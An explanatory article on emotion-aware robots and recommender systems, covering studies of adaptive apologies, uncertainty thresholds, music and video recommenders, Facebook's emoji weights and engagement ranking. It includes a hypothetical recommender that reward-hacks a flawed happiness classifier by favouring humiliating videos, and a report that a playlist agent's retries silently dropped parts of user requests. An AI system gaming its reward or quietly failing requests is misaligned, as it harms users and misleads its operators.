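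In bad situations, however, viewers rated the robot as more empathic when it responded as if things were going well. A questionnaire in Cramer's doctoral thesis, *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems* (2010), appears to come from the same experiment and suggests an explanation. One of the statements used to measure empathy was that the robot tried to keep the person from worrying, and a cheerful robot may seem to be doing that. If so, a system can get a good empathy score while responding to the wrong emotion. The viewers were also judging a response to someone else, and people who are distressed themselves may be less forgiving of a cheerful response.

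*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) tested people who were interacting with a robot themselves. A wheeled service robot brought 40 participants the materials for filling bags of candy, and the researchers had it stop too far away twice. One time it gave a fixed apology. The other time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model described the person's emotion from a few seconds of video and rewrote the apology to match. Someone who laughed at the mistake heard a compliment on their laugh before the apology.

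Thirty-one of the 40 participants preferred the adapted apology, but a failed delivery reduced trust, compared with a successful one, by about the same amount with either apology. Hong and colleagues also compared the model's descriptions with what participants wrote about their own feelings, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.70 among people who preferred the adapted apology and 0.68 among those who preferred the fixed one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The preference therefore doesn't seem to have depended much on whether the model identified the person's feelings correctly.

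So a slightly misjudged apology probably does little harm for most people. But the interviewers asked participants whether they preferred the "emotion-aware" apology, which may have made it sound like the better one. The average also doesn't show strong individual reactions, such as that of one participant who found the repeated apology "very disrespectful".

Other experiments can't show the harm done by wrong labels because the researchers excluded the sessions in which recognition failed. Buracchio, Callegari and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution*, excluded three conversations in which a robot's emotion labels scored below 75% against human annotators' labels. One of the excluded participants, whose robot scored 67%, felt that it did not fully understand them. This filtering makes sense in a study of what good matching does, but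 the ratings of the robot then apply only to sessions in which recognition worked.

### Asking, abstaining and letting people correct the label

Making a label much more accurate is hard, but designers can often reduce the harm from acting on a wrong one. A homework program can show a "need a hint?" button instead of opening the hint, and a music service can put a calmer song next in the queue, where the listener can delete it. A milder action usually helps less too, so it lowers the threshold for acting only if the harm from a wrong label (C) shrinks by a larger factor than the benefit from a right one (B).

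When the system asks, the person's answer replaces the label. Suppose a question loses everyone the equivalent of a quarter of B in time and irritation, and frustrated people say yes and then get the full benefit. Asking is then worth pB − B/4 on average. Acting without asking is worth pB − (1 − p)B if C equals B. Doing nothing is worth zero.

| Chance that the label is right | Ask | Act without asking | Best choice |
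|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.15B | −0.80B | do nothing |
| 30% | +0.05B | −0.40B | ask |
| 67% | +0.42B | +0.33B | ask |
| 90% | +0.65B | +0.80B | act |

With these values, the program should do nothing when the probability of frustration is below 25%, ask the user when it is between 25% and 75%, and act when it is above 75%. In the setting where frustration is present 20% of the time, acting on every alert is better than doing nothing, but asking is better still.

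In the 5% setting, 95 of every 135 questions go to people who aren't frustrated, and the tenth such question is more annoying than the first. A sensible program would therefore limit how often it asks. It could also become more cautious after mistakes. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) recommends that a robot switch to asking for confirmation, or to a safer fallback, after repeated errors, because two errors can be enough to make people less willing to give it work. Those were errors in delivering objects and information, but a program could similarly count how often users reject its emotion labels.

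Doing nothing when the label is uncertain, which engineers call *abstaining*, can also annoy users. Lim and Yalçin report that players were most irritated by a version of MAX that showed no emotion, and that a calming gesture eased their frustration. When doing nothing annoys people, a correct response brings more benefit, so acting is worthwhile at a lower level of confidence.

A system can also show its inference and let the person correct it, as MindMirror does for office workers. In *Appearance of a Robot Affects the Impact of its Behaviour*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues (2016) gave students mock job interviews with a robot that either approved or disapproved of their answers. Disapproval made the students more anxious about the robot's ability to communicate. Złotowski and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that a robot that disagrees with someone should show what it understood.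 A system that infers emotions could ask, "You seem stuck, is that right?", and the answer would give the developer a self-report to check the label against.

### Why tests on recordings aren't enough

Geršak, McCrea and Novak (2016), in *Measuring the Effect of Classification Accuracy on User Experience*, note that researchers usually measure accuracy offline, on previously recorded data. Such data can't capture how people in an affective loop react to the system.

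In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues had 20 people talk to a robot whose language model had instructions to evoke a particular emotion, such as surprise, disgust or sadness. Beforehand, 16 described themselves as calm or attentive, three as neutral and one as surprised. After the first conversation, three said they were sad. Participants also tended to look serious and concentrated while talking to the robot, even when they were enjoying it, which caused errors in the face recognition.

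People may also change their behaviour on purpose. Novak and colleagues point out that if a program tells a user it made a task harder because they were breathing slowly, the user can breathe faster to get an easier one. Breathing rate then no longer indicates what it did in the training data.

This feedback can make accuracy misleading even if the detector itself stays the same. Suppose the homework program's help reduces frustration from 20% of moments to 5%. The share of alerts that are right falls from 67% to 30%, so the program looks worse because it succeeded. If its interruptions then raise frustration from 5% to 20%, the share rises from 30% back to 67%, because the program is detecting frustration that it caused.

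A better test is to have the program ignore a random half of its alerts and compare how people fare afterwards. The average difference between the alerts it acted on and those it ignored estimates pB − (1 − p)C, without anyone having to know p, B or C separately. Tests on users can also show when a more accurate label isn't worth having. *User Experience With Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Methods for an Affective Exergame* (Darzi, McCrea and Novak, 2021) compared five ways of adjusting the difficulty of an exercise game. Adding bodily measurements made the classification more accurate but did not improve players' experience.

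Ignoring alerts at random misses effects that build up, such as growing irritation with a program that keeps interrupting. To measure those, developers need to give some people a version that never adapts and others the adaptive version, then follow both groups for weeks.

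## How recommender systems use emotion

A music service can act on unreliable emotion labels because a listener can skip a wrong song within seconds. But the service already has a history of what each listener played and skipped, and it can ask listeners what mood they are in. Using a camera or wristband to detect emotion is worth the trouble only if it leads to better recommendations than those two simpler sources.

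### Three stages

Hasan and Bunescu surveyed 207 papers and described a general design with three stages: a model of the user's state, emotional features of the items, and a re-ranking of candidates.

The user model can be an emotion label, a list of numbers with no emotional names, or a record of lasting taste. One film recommender in the survey gives each film a list of 22 emotions, with a 1 for the five most frequent in its reviews and plot summaries and a 0 for the rest. The software multiplies each list by the viewer's rating of the film and adds up the results. Someone who gave five stars to a film marked for fear and two stars to one marked for hope gets 5 for fear and 2 for hope. This profile changes little with the viewer's mood from day to day. Systems that work with lasting attitudes like these, mostly by mining reviews for opinions, far outnumber those that estimate an emotion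 or a mood.

Item features can come from reviews, as in that film recommender, or from the item itself, such as the faces in a trailer.

The candidates for re-ranking often come from *collaborative filtering*, which recommends what people with similar histories liked. The emotion label changes only the order of these candidates, so even a badly wrong label can only promote something the person would probably like at another time.

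### A simple ranking formula

The re-ranking can be as simple as a weighted average of predicted liking and emotional closeness:

score = (1 − λ) · L + λ · (1 − d/√2)

L is the predicted liking, from 0 to 1. d is the distance between the listener's label and the song on a square with valence along one side and arousal along the other. Both scales run from 0 to 1, so the largest possible distance is √2. λ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight given to emotion.

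The example below uses valence and energy values for two songs from a thesis by Zeng (2025), *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input*, with energy standing in for arousal. "I'm Yours" by Jason Mraz has a valence of 0.71 and an energy of 0.44, and "Numb" by Linkin Park has a valence of 0.21 and an energy of 0.87. The liking values below are invented, and so is the listener's label, a pleasant and calm state with valence 0.70 and arousal 0.30.

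| | "I'm Yours" | "Numb" |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted liking | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Distance from the label | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Closeness | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Score if λ = 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Score if λ = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The listener's favourite, "Numb", ranks first until λ reaches about 0.32, and above that the calmer "I'm Yours" does. If the label is wrong and the listener is actually angry (valence 0.20, arousal 0.85), the correct label at λ = 0.5 would give "Numb" a score of 0.94 and "I'm Yours" 0.62, so the wrong label has put the worse song first. At λ = 0.2, the service would have played "Numb" with either label. A low λ protects people from wrong labels, but it also loses most of the benefit of correct ones.

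Always playing the closest song would soon become repetitive, so Zeng's software draws songs at random, weighting each by exp(−d/k). If k is 0.2, the calm listener is about 21 times as likely to hear "I'm Yours" as "Numb". A larger k makes the choice more random.

The formula also assumes that people want music that resembles their present state. A designer who wanted to improve the listener's mood instead would measure the distance from a different point. *Towards Emotion-aware Recommender Systems* describes software that doesn't need a point chosen in advance. It stores each rating with the emotions the person felt at the time, then uses that record to estimate whether a new item suits the person's current state. If someone has always rated loud music highly when sad, the system can learn that. The researchers tested this approach offline.

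### Mood helped, momentary emotion didn't

Designers also have to decide which kind of state to put into the formula, such as mood or momentary emotion. Piazza, Kröckel and Bodendorf (2017), in *Emotions and fashion recommendations*, compared the two as predictors of people's opinions of fashion products. They collected 10,816 ratings of 64 products from 337 people. Participants reported their mood on the PANAS questionnaire, which lists words such as "enthusiastic" and "upset", and their emotion on the Self-Assessment Manikin, a set of cartoon figures for pleasure, arousal and dominance.

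The researchers used a *factorization machine*, which predicts a rating y as

y = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Each x represents a fact about the situation, such as who is rating, which product they are rating, or how cheerful they feel. Each fact has a weight w and a short list of numbers v. To find the effect of a pair of facts, the model multiplies their lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This lets it learn, for example, that people in a low mood rate bright colours lower than usual.

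Piazza and colleagues then tested predictions for new products that nobody had rated. Adding mood made the predictions more accurate, but adding emotion made them less accurate. Hasan and Bunescu's explanation is that emotions pass too quickly to provide much information about a product. Participants reported both states themselves, so a faulty sensor can't have caused the result, and a perfect emotion detector would presumably not have helped.

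This result may not apply to music. A passing feeling might matter more when someone chooses a song for the next three minutes than when they choose a coat to wear for years. The test was also run offline, without live shoppers.

### Faces, skin and pulse

EmoWare, a video recommender by Tripathi, Ashwin and Ram Mohana Reddy (2019), judges how well a recommendation worked by how strongly the viewer responds to the video. It estimates this from the viewer's facial expressions and actions in the interface, and works with three emotions: joy, sadness and fear. An earlier system, described in *Role of intensity of emotions for effective personalized video recommendation*, did much the same with a webcam and YouTube videos.

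Like Aura, EmoWare stores a value for each action in each situation, but it uses reinforcement learning to adjust these values after observing the results. One of its two methods, Q-learning, uses this rule:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the stored value of showing video a in situation s, r is the reward, and s′ is the situation that follows. max Q(s′,a′) is the value of the best video available next. α sets how fast stored values change, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The other method, SARSA, uses the value of the video the system actually shows next instead of the value of the best one.

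Suppose a video's stored value is 0.50, the viewer's reaction earns a reward of 1, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The best next video has a value of 0.60, but the system experiments with one that has a value of 0.20. Q-learning raises the stored value to about 0.60, while SARSA raises it to only about 0.57 because it uses the value of the experimental video instead of the best one. EmoWare uses these methods to train a neural network that learns patterns in what a person watches and produces new sequences of videos.

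In a month-long evaluation with real users, EmoWare outperformed earlier methods. But it also used different learning rules and a different neural network, so the improvement may not come from its use of facial expressions. Running the same system with the camera switched off would show how much the camera contributes. The choice of reward also needs care, because people can react strongly to a video they wish they had never seen.

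Researchers turned to sensors partly because most viewers never rate anything. Wang and Zhao (2022), in *Affective video recommender systems*, reviewed 92 publications and noted that a camera or pulse sensor can collect reactions without effort from the viewer. One system estimated viewers' pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, then predicted their ratings and whether they would watch similar videos. Publications peaked at 14 in 2018 and then declined, so interest in the field seems to have faded.

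Hasan and Bunescu list music recommenders that combine skin conductance with pulse or heart-rate variation, and a tourism system that combines it with an electrocardiogram. They report that neural networks trained on such signals predicted emotions better than older classifiers. Better prediction improves the model of the user, but it doesn't show that anyone liked the recommended songs more. Such sensors may also confuse excitement with anger, much as smartwatches confuse excitement with stress.

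*Affective Recommendation Through Physiological and Multimodal User Modeling*, presented at a 2026 conference, found that adding brain signals to information about the content and the person's interactions can make predictions more accurate. However, few people wear a device that records brain activity while they choose a film.

A sensor can also play a smaller part. *Moodplay* (Andjelkovic, Parra and O'Donovan, 2018) describes a music system in which the listener names a target mood and the software picks songs to move them towards it. The system uses skin conductance only to check whether the change happened, so a bad reading can make the check wrong without affecting the target mood.

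### Spotify's patent on speech

In January 2021, the US patent office granted Spotify a patent called *Identification of taste attributes from an audio signal*. It describes software that would analyse a person's speech and background noise to choose what to play. The software would estimate emotional state, gender, age and accent from the voice, and use the background noise to tell whether the person was alone or in company. The stated advantage was that people would have to type in less information about their tastes.

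In April 2021, the digital rights organisation Access Now asked Spotify to abandon the technology. Spotify answered that it had never put the invention into its products and had no plans to. In May, a coalition of more than 180 musicians and organisations asked for a firmer promise never to use, license or sell it. They argued that a company monitoring people's emotions could manipulate them, that guessing gender from a voice would discriminate against trans and non-binary people, and that a listening device would collect private information. They also feared that the technology would deepen inequality in the music industry.

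A patent's owner doesn't have to show that the invention benefits listeners. There is reason to doubt that this one would, since El-Tawil and colleagues' speech model could not predict how aroused people felt in unscripted monologues. The proposed software would have recorded people's voices to replace a question that most of them could answer in a second.

### Typing, scrolling and posting

Some recommenders do not use emotion labels. Yousefian Jazi, Kaedi and Fatemi (2021) argued in *An emotion-aware music recommender system* that errors in estimating an emotion lead to errors in choosing the music, so they matched people's behaviour to songs directly. Their software keeps running averages of the number of keystrokes, how long the person holds each key, the number of mouse clicks, and how long they hold the button. Whenever someone picks a track, the software stores these four averages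 with the track and an estimated rating from 1 to 5, based on whether the person clicked on, played or downloaded it.

To recommend a song, the software compares the current numbers with the stored ones and averages the past ratings, giving more weight to moments that resemble the present. For example, if someone rated a song 5 in a moment with similarity 0.9 and 2 in a moment with similarity 0.6, the predicted rating is (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 2) / 1.5 = 3.8.

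Yousefian Jazi and colleagues report high accuracy compared with previous methods. Their approach also doesn't depend on a link between typing and emotion. Fast typing may mean anger, a deadline or a good idea, but the software works as long as the person wants similar music each time they type that way. The drawback is that the software gives listeners no label to correct, such as "sad", and they can't tell it that their average key-hold time is misleading.

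Other systems infer an emotion from behaviour. *Mapping Emotional Dynamics Through Music Consumption Patterns* groups a person's listening habits by sound and time of day, then assigns an emotion to each habit. In a test with 14 people, the method captured individual emotional trends. But a label computed entirely from listening history adds no information to that history, which an ordinary recommender already has, though it may make the history easier to use or explain.

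In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) describe a social media recommender that normally ranks videos by expected engagement. When a user's negative emotional states persist for three days, it switches to a reinforcement learning policy that also rewards emotional recovery. They report better recovery, steadier emotions and strong retention of engagement.

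However, the test used 1,000 simulated users over 30 simulated days. The emotion labels came from sorting the simulated behaviour into groups and naming each one. A group that scrolled a lot and watched little was labelled "stressed", and one with a burst of likes and shares was labelled "excited". So "recovery" means that a simulated user began to scroll and click differently. One reason to distrust the labels is that longer watching was among the strongest predictors of both stress and happiness the next day.

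Written posts are closer to what people choose to say about themselves. One music recommender in Hasan and Bunescu's survey sorts microblog posts into 2, 7 or 21 emotions and links them to songs the person played around the same time. But the emotion expressed in a post may differ from what the person felt, because people also write with their readers in mind.

### Moods that people choose

The music service Deezer has a feature called Flow that plays an endless personal mix. Users complained that it played songs at the wrong time, such as calm music at a Friday night party. *Flow Moods* (Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues, 2022) describes Deezer's solution, a wheel from which users choose Chill, Focus, Melancholy, Motivation, Party, or You & Me.

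For Flow Moods, professional curators marked thousands of songs as fitting or not fitting each mood. A neural network turned each recording into 256 numbers, and six classifiers learned from the curators' examples to give every song a score between 0 and 1 for each mood. Flow Moods then takes songs close to the listener's taste and drops those that score below a fixed threshold. Unlike a weighted average, this rule excludes a song that doesn't fit the mood, however much the listener is predicted to like it. If too few songs are left, the service uses a list chosen in advance.

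Deezer launched the feature worldwide in October 2021, and millions of people used it every day. Over two weeks in April 2022, Motivation was always the most popular mood, Party rose on Fridays and weekends, and Focus was more common on weekdays. Bontempelli and colleagues report that a larger share of listeners used Flow after the launch, but they withheld the figures and described no comparison group. People wanted the feature, but these results can't show how much it improved their listening.

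The wheel's labels mix feelings with activities, which is an advantage because users can say directly what they want to hear. Someone who taps "Party" is asking for party music, even if they don't feel festive yet. A system using a sensor would have to estimate the person's state and then guess what they want to hear in that state.

Moodplay lets people express a mood by moving around a map that places 4,927 artists among 266 moods, with similar moods close together. The user enters at least three favourite artists, and the software places a marker at the average of their positions. It finds artists within a circle around the marker, keeps the ten that sound most like the favourites, and recommends the five closest to the marker.

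Andjelkovic and colleagues gave each of 279 people one of four versions, all using the same underlying method. The first showed only a list. The second added the map but kept the marker fixed, and the third let people drag the marker and resize the circle. The fourth also took the marker's earlier positions into account. Participants rated statements from 1 to 100.

| Average agreement | List only | Fixed marker | Movable marker | Movable marker with trail |
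|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendations were accurate | 36.2 | 40.7 | 49.8 | 38.7 |
| I could control the recommendations | 42.7 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 52.7 |
| The interface was confusing | 23.1 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 52.6 |

People who could move a marker thought the recommendations were more accurate than people who had only a list, but the two groups' star ratings of the artists did not clearly differ. Being able to steer may have made equally good recommendations seem better. It also let people keep searching, and they requested more lists (2.3 on average, compared with 1.9).

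The researchers also asked participants about their mood beforehand. Their mood had no detectable effect on which favourite artists they entered. Among the artists they rated, uneasy music made up 20% of the mood weight for participants who felt uneasy, compared with 16% for everyone else. If the mood people report affects their choices this little, sensing their mood is unlikely to predict those choices much better.

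An offline test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. On 2,548 ratings, the best method had an average error of 0.90 stars without the artists' mood tags and 0.89 with them. The tags describe the music, not the listener, but any emotional re-ranking would use them as its item features.

Zeng's thesis found a larger benefit. Participants chose a mood and rated two songs without knowing which system had picked each one. The baseline system picked tracks similar to the person's favourites, and the other system weighted the same kind of candidates by mood. The mood-based songs averaged 3.59 out of 5 and the baseline songs 2.67.

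This study directly compares a self-chosen mood with listening history, but it had only six participants and 27 ratings per system, three for each of the nine moods. The average rating rose from 2.33 to 5.00 for "relaxed" but didn't change for "distressed" or "stimulated". The statistical test also treated the 27 ratings as independent, although each person gave several, so the reported p-value of 0.010 overstates the evidence.

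### Typing a request to a language model

Language models let listeners ask for a much wider range of moods than a wheel with six choices does. *Text2Playlist* (Delcluze et al., 2025) describes a Deezer tool that builds a personal playlist from whatever the user types. About 80% of searches on Deezer name a particular song, artist or album. The other 20% are broader, and the ordinary search bar handles long, broad requests badly.

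The strongest evidence from a live system comes from NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese streaming service. *Melo* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the language-model agent behind the service's playlist tool, Muse Mix, which more than a million people have used. The agent works out what the user is asking for, plans which search tools to use, runs them, checks the results and assembles a playlist with a short explanation. It checks names against the catalogue because a language model may interpret "Africa" as the continent when the user wants the song by Toto.

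If too few songs match, the agent works out why and searches again. One user asked for "niche Icelandic post-punk", and the first search found three songs. The agent widened the region to the Nordic countries, added alternative rock, and searched for music with a "cold Icelandic atmosphere". It found 42 candidates and made a playlist of 15 songs. The user had not mentioned coldness or atmosphere; the model added that mood. Wang and colleagues also found that retries could silently drop part of a request, so someone who asked for calm songs might get songs that aren't calm.

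For a month, NetEase gave some users access to Muse Mix alongside its existing playlists, while a control group had only the existing ones. Access raised the main measure of playlist retention by more than two percentage points and a measure of engagement by more than one minute. This comparison can't show whether the gains came from requests for moods, genres or half-remembered lyrics, or from having a new feature to try. The agent does not sense emotion, so the test provides no evidence about detecting emotion with cameras or microphones.

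A platform of this size could test mood sensing directly by comparing three groups of listeners. The first group's playlists would depend on listening history alone, the second group would also pick a mood, and software would estimate the mood of the third. The estimate would only need to work as well as the listener's own choice, because it would save a tap. The platform would then have to decide whether saving that tap justifies recording people's faces or voices.

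## What an emotion-aware recommender should aim for

Even if a music service could detect with certainty that a listener is sad, it would still have to choose between a sad song and a cheerful one. That choice depends on what the service is meant to achieve.

Designers can choose among four main aims: matching a person's mood, repairing it, serving a goal the person has stated (such as getting to sleep), and maximising engagement, meaning clicks, replies, watch time and other measurable reactions. Researchers often blur these aims. Hasan and Bunescu say the field aims to align recommendations with people's affective states, but their examples include relaxing music after a stressful day, which is closer to repair. The aims lead to different choices in three hard cases.

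| | Match the mood | Repair it | Serve a stated goal | Maximise engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grieving listener who wants sad music | sad songs | cheerful songs | sad songs | whatever delays the "stop" button |
| A reader who keeps clicking on infuriating posts | more infuriating posts | soothing posts | perhaps the news without the insults | more infuriating posts |
| Someone whose mood has been low for weeks | gloomy content every day | upbeat content every day | help with sleep, company or work | whatever they pause on |

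### Why people choose sad music

Mood repair may be the wrong aim for a recommender, because sad people don't always want to feel less sad and cheerful content may not help them. Taruffi and Koelsch (2014), in *The Paradox of Music-Evoked Sadness*, surveyed 772 people about sad music and found that it evoked nostalgia more often than sadness. People also valued sad music because it helped them regulate their emotions and let them feel sadness without real-life consequences. A grieving listener who puts on a slow song may be remembering someone, and a service that switched to dance music would interrupt that.

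A survey records what people believe music does for them, and they could be wrong. Millgram, Joormann and colleagues (2015), in *Sad as a Matter of Choice?*, found that depressed people chose sad music more often than other people did. They suggested that depressed people may sometimes be motivated to maintain their sadness. Yoon, Verona and colleagues (2020), in *Why do depressed people prefer sad music?*, repeated the music experiment and asked participants for their reasons. Depressed participants mostly said the sad pieces were relaxing or soothing.

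The choice of song is consistent with both explanations, but they have opposite implications for a recommender. The second also makes matching and repair less distinct, because a slow, sad song can match a listener's mood and still make them feel better. A designer who defines repair as playing songs with higher valence would rule that song out.

Trials of music therapy offer some evidence that music can lift a low mood. Aalbers, Fusar-Poli and colleagues (2017) pooled nine small trials with 421 participants in *Music therapy for depression*. Adding music therapy to usual treatment reduced symptoms more in the short term than usual treatment alone. But a music therapist works with the patient, so the benefit may not carry over to a playlist. A more relevant trial would randomly assign sad volunteers to hear songs that match their mood, cheerful songs or songs they choose themselves, then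 ask how they felt an hour later and a week later.

### When a low mood lasts for weeks

A feed that makes thousands of choices for someone whose mood stays low can do more harm than one badly chosen song. The young people interviewed for *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* described feeds that picked up a low mood and amplified it. A 19-year-old woman said she would hesitate over a few Instagram videos that reflected how she felt, "and then it just spirals". Some participants said content linked to past difficulties kept appearing after their circumstances had changed.

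A feed can grow gloomier without using an emotion label. Suppose 10% of someone's feed is gloomy, they are twice as likely to pause on a gloomy video as on any other, and the software sets each new mix in proportion to the pauses. The ratio of gloomy to other videos then doubles with every update. It starts at 1:9 and reaches 16:9 after four updates, when 64% of the feed is gloomy. Real feeds have more inputs and some limits, but the direction would be the same.

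The interviews can't show how common such spirals are, or how much the feed worsened anyone's mood. Someone who feels low may look for gloomy videos anyway.

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective AI Safety* that harm of this kind is easy to miss because it builds up gradually. A reviewer could approve every video in the feed and still miss the effect of the whole sequence. The paper also describes *affective self-alienation*, in which a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the system's influence instead of their own values. The argument is philosophical, and the effect would be hard to measure, partly because the changed responses would feel natural to the person. But it suggests that developers should check what a person has seen over a month, as well as each item.

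A recommender could take the modest step of limiting the share of gloomy content it shows. This would stop the spiral of gloomy recommendations without requiring the service to decide how the person ought to feel. Someone who has been low for weeks may need a friend or a doctor more than a funny video, so constant cheerfulness isn't an obvious remedy.

### The reader who keeps clicking on what angers them

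Much of the evidence on engagement comes from social media feeds, which use people's clicks and other reactions rather than a camera or wristband that senses emotions. Researchers measure the emotion in the posts or ask readers how they feel.

Anger produces many reactions, so a feed that treats each reply as a sign of interest would show an angry reader more ragebait. In *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of ragebait on Japanese X, software labelled 52% of replies to ragebait as negative, compared with 21% of replies to other posts.

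Facebook did something similar from 2017, when its ranking software counted each emoji reaction, such as "love", "sad" or "angry", as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, which was based on internal documents. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that Facebook saw choosing an emoji as a sign that the post had made a stronger emotional impression, because it takes an extra step. A post with 30 angry reactions therefore earned 150 points, while a post with 100 likes earned 100. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline and graphic made anger seem to count for more than happy reactions, when the fivefold weight applied to all the emoji.

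The equal weights were part of the problem, because the formula treated a strong reaction as a wish for more. Mark Zuckerberg had told a user who wanted a "dislike" button to use the angry face. In December 2019, a Facebook researcher warned that using it this way did the opposite of what the user intended, according to a news report that Canal Meio republished. An angry reaction was worth four likes at the time, so using it to object to a post counted as asking for more posts like it.

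Facebook's research in 2018 also found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to include misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. The company dropped a proposal to reduce the weights in 2019, but cut them to one and a half likes in 2020, as The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports. It later reduced the weight of the angry reaction to zero. The post with 30 angry reactions would have earned 45 points under the 2020 weights and none after the later change.

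### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the effect of engagement ranking on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in a random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

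The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the algorithm's tweets, in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary from tweet to tweet.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author seemed to express | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, but Milli and colleagues' participants wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm also made readers feel slightly happier (+0.12), so it seems to have raised emotion in general, and anger most of all. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they rated twenty tweets one by one, which is unlike scrolling.

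The gap between what people react to and what they want could come from replies. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in posts with those 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held. Posts from accounts people followed were broadly in line with their values (average correlation 0.30). But among these posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to express other values (−0.15).

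People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, while their replies were less consistent with their values. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a person who argues with a post may receive more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. It also rests on few cases, since replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions they recorded. The mismatch between replies and values was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and it disappeared for Republicans when the study was repeated.

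If a reader is angry about a real injustice, a feed that tried to repair their mood by replacing the news with soothing videos would leave them calmer but less informed. Anger alone doesn't show that a post was a bad recommendation, so a service needs to know whether the reader is glad to have seen it.

### When emotion becomes the reward

Using a camera to reward happiness instead of clicks may not solve this, because the classifier can mislabel other expressions as happiness. Suppose an imaginary video service earns a point whenever its classifier labels a viewer "happy". The classifier gives that label to 80% of amused viewers, 10% of unmoved viewers and 60% of wincing viewers, whose stretched mouths it misclassifies as smiles. The service can show a comedy sketch, a prank or a humiliating talent-show audition.

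| | Comedy sketch | Prank | Humiliating audition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers who are amused | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Viewers who wince | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Viewers who are unmoved | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Labelled "happy" | 45% | 52% | 59% |
| Glad the next day that they watched | 40% | 15% | 10% |

For the audition, the share of viewers labelled "happy" is 0.2 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%, or 59%. Because of the classifier's mistake, this is the highest reward, so the software would learn to show the audition most often. With a perfect classifier, the software would instead favour the prank, which briefly amuses 60% of viewers but leaves few of them glad they watched. The sketch would get the highest reward only if the service asked people the next day whether they were glad they watched.

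An accuracy test before launch would probably miss the fault. If 30% of viewers in an ordinary mix of videos are amused, 2% wince and 68% are unmoved, the classifier is right 86% of the time. On the audition it is right only 53% of the time. As the service learns from the reward, it therefore moves away from the kind of videos its developers tested the classifier on and towards those where mistakes raise the score. Computer scientists call it *reward hacking* when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

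Rewarding improvement instead of happiness creates another loophole. Suppose the service earns points when a viewer's valence rises but loses none when it falls. It can show a distressing clip that lowers valence from 0.6 to 0.3, follow it with a funny one that restores it to 0.6, and earn 0.3 for leaving the viewer where they started. Subtracting points for every fall closes this loophole, but the service would still have no record of people who closed the app in annoyance unless its designers counted leaving as a bad outcome.

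### How much feeds change feelings

The risks of using emotion as a reward depend partly on how strongly a feed can affect people. In the best-known experiment, run on Facebook for one week in January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock changed the News Feeds of 689,003 people (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). For one group, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time the feed loaded. Another group lost negative posts in the same way, and control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

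The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words (down 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand) and more negative words (up 0.04 points). Those who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words (down 0.07 points) and more positive ones (up 0.06 points). The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that even the smallest would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

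A critic in The Conversation replied that an effect this small could come from copied text or sarcasm, and that single words are a poor guide to emotion. The study also measured the emotions people expressed, not the ones they felt. People who see fewer cheerful posts may write less cheerfully without feeling any different.

The experiment caused a public outcry because Facebook had not asked participants for specific consent. Kramer and colleagues treated agreement to the site's data use policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, stood by the decision to publish but wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining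 informed consent and letting participants opt out. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, avoided the problem by observing Twitter users without changing their feeds, though observation gives weaker evidence of cause and effect.

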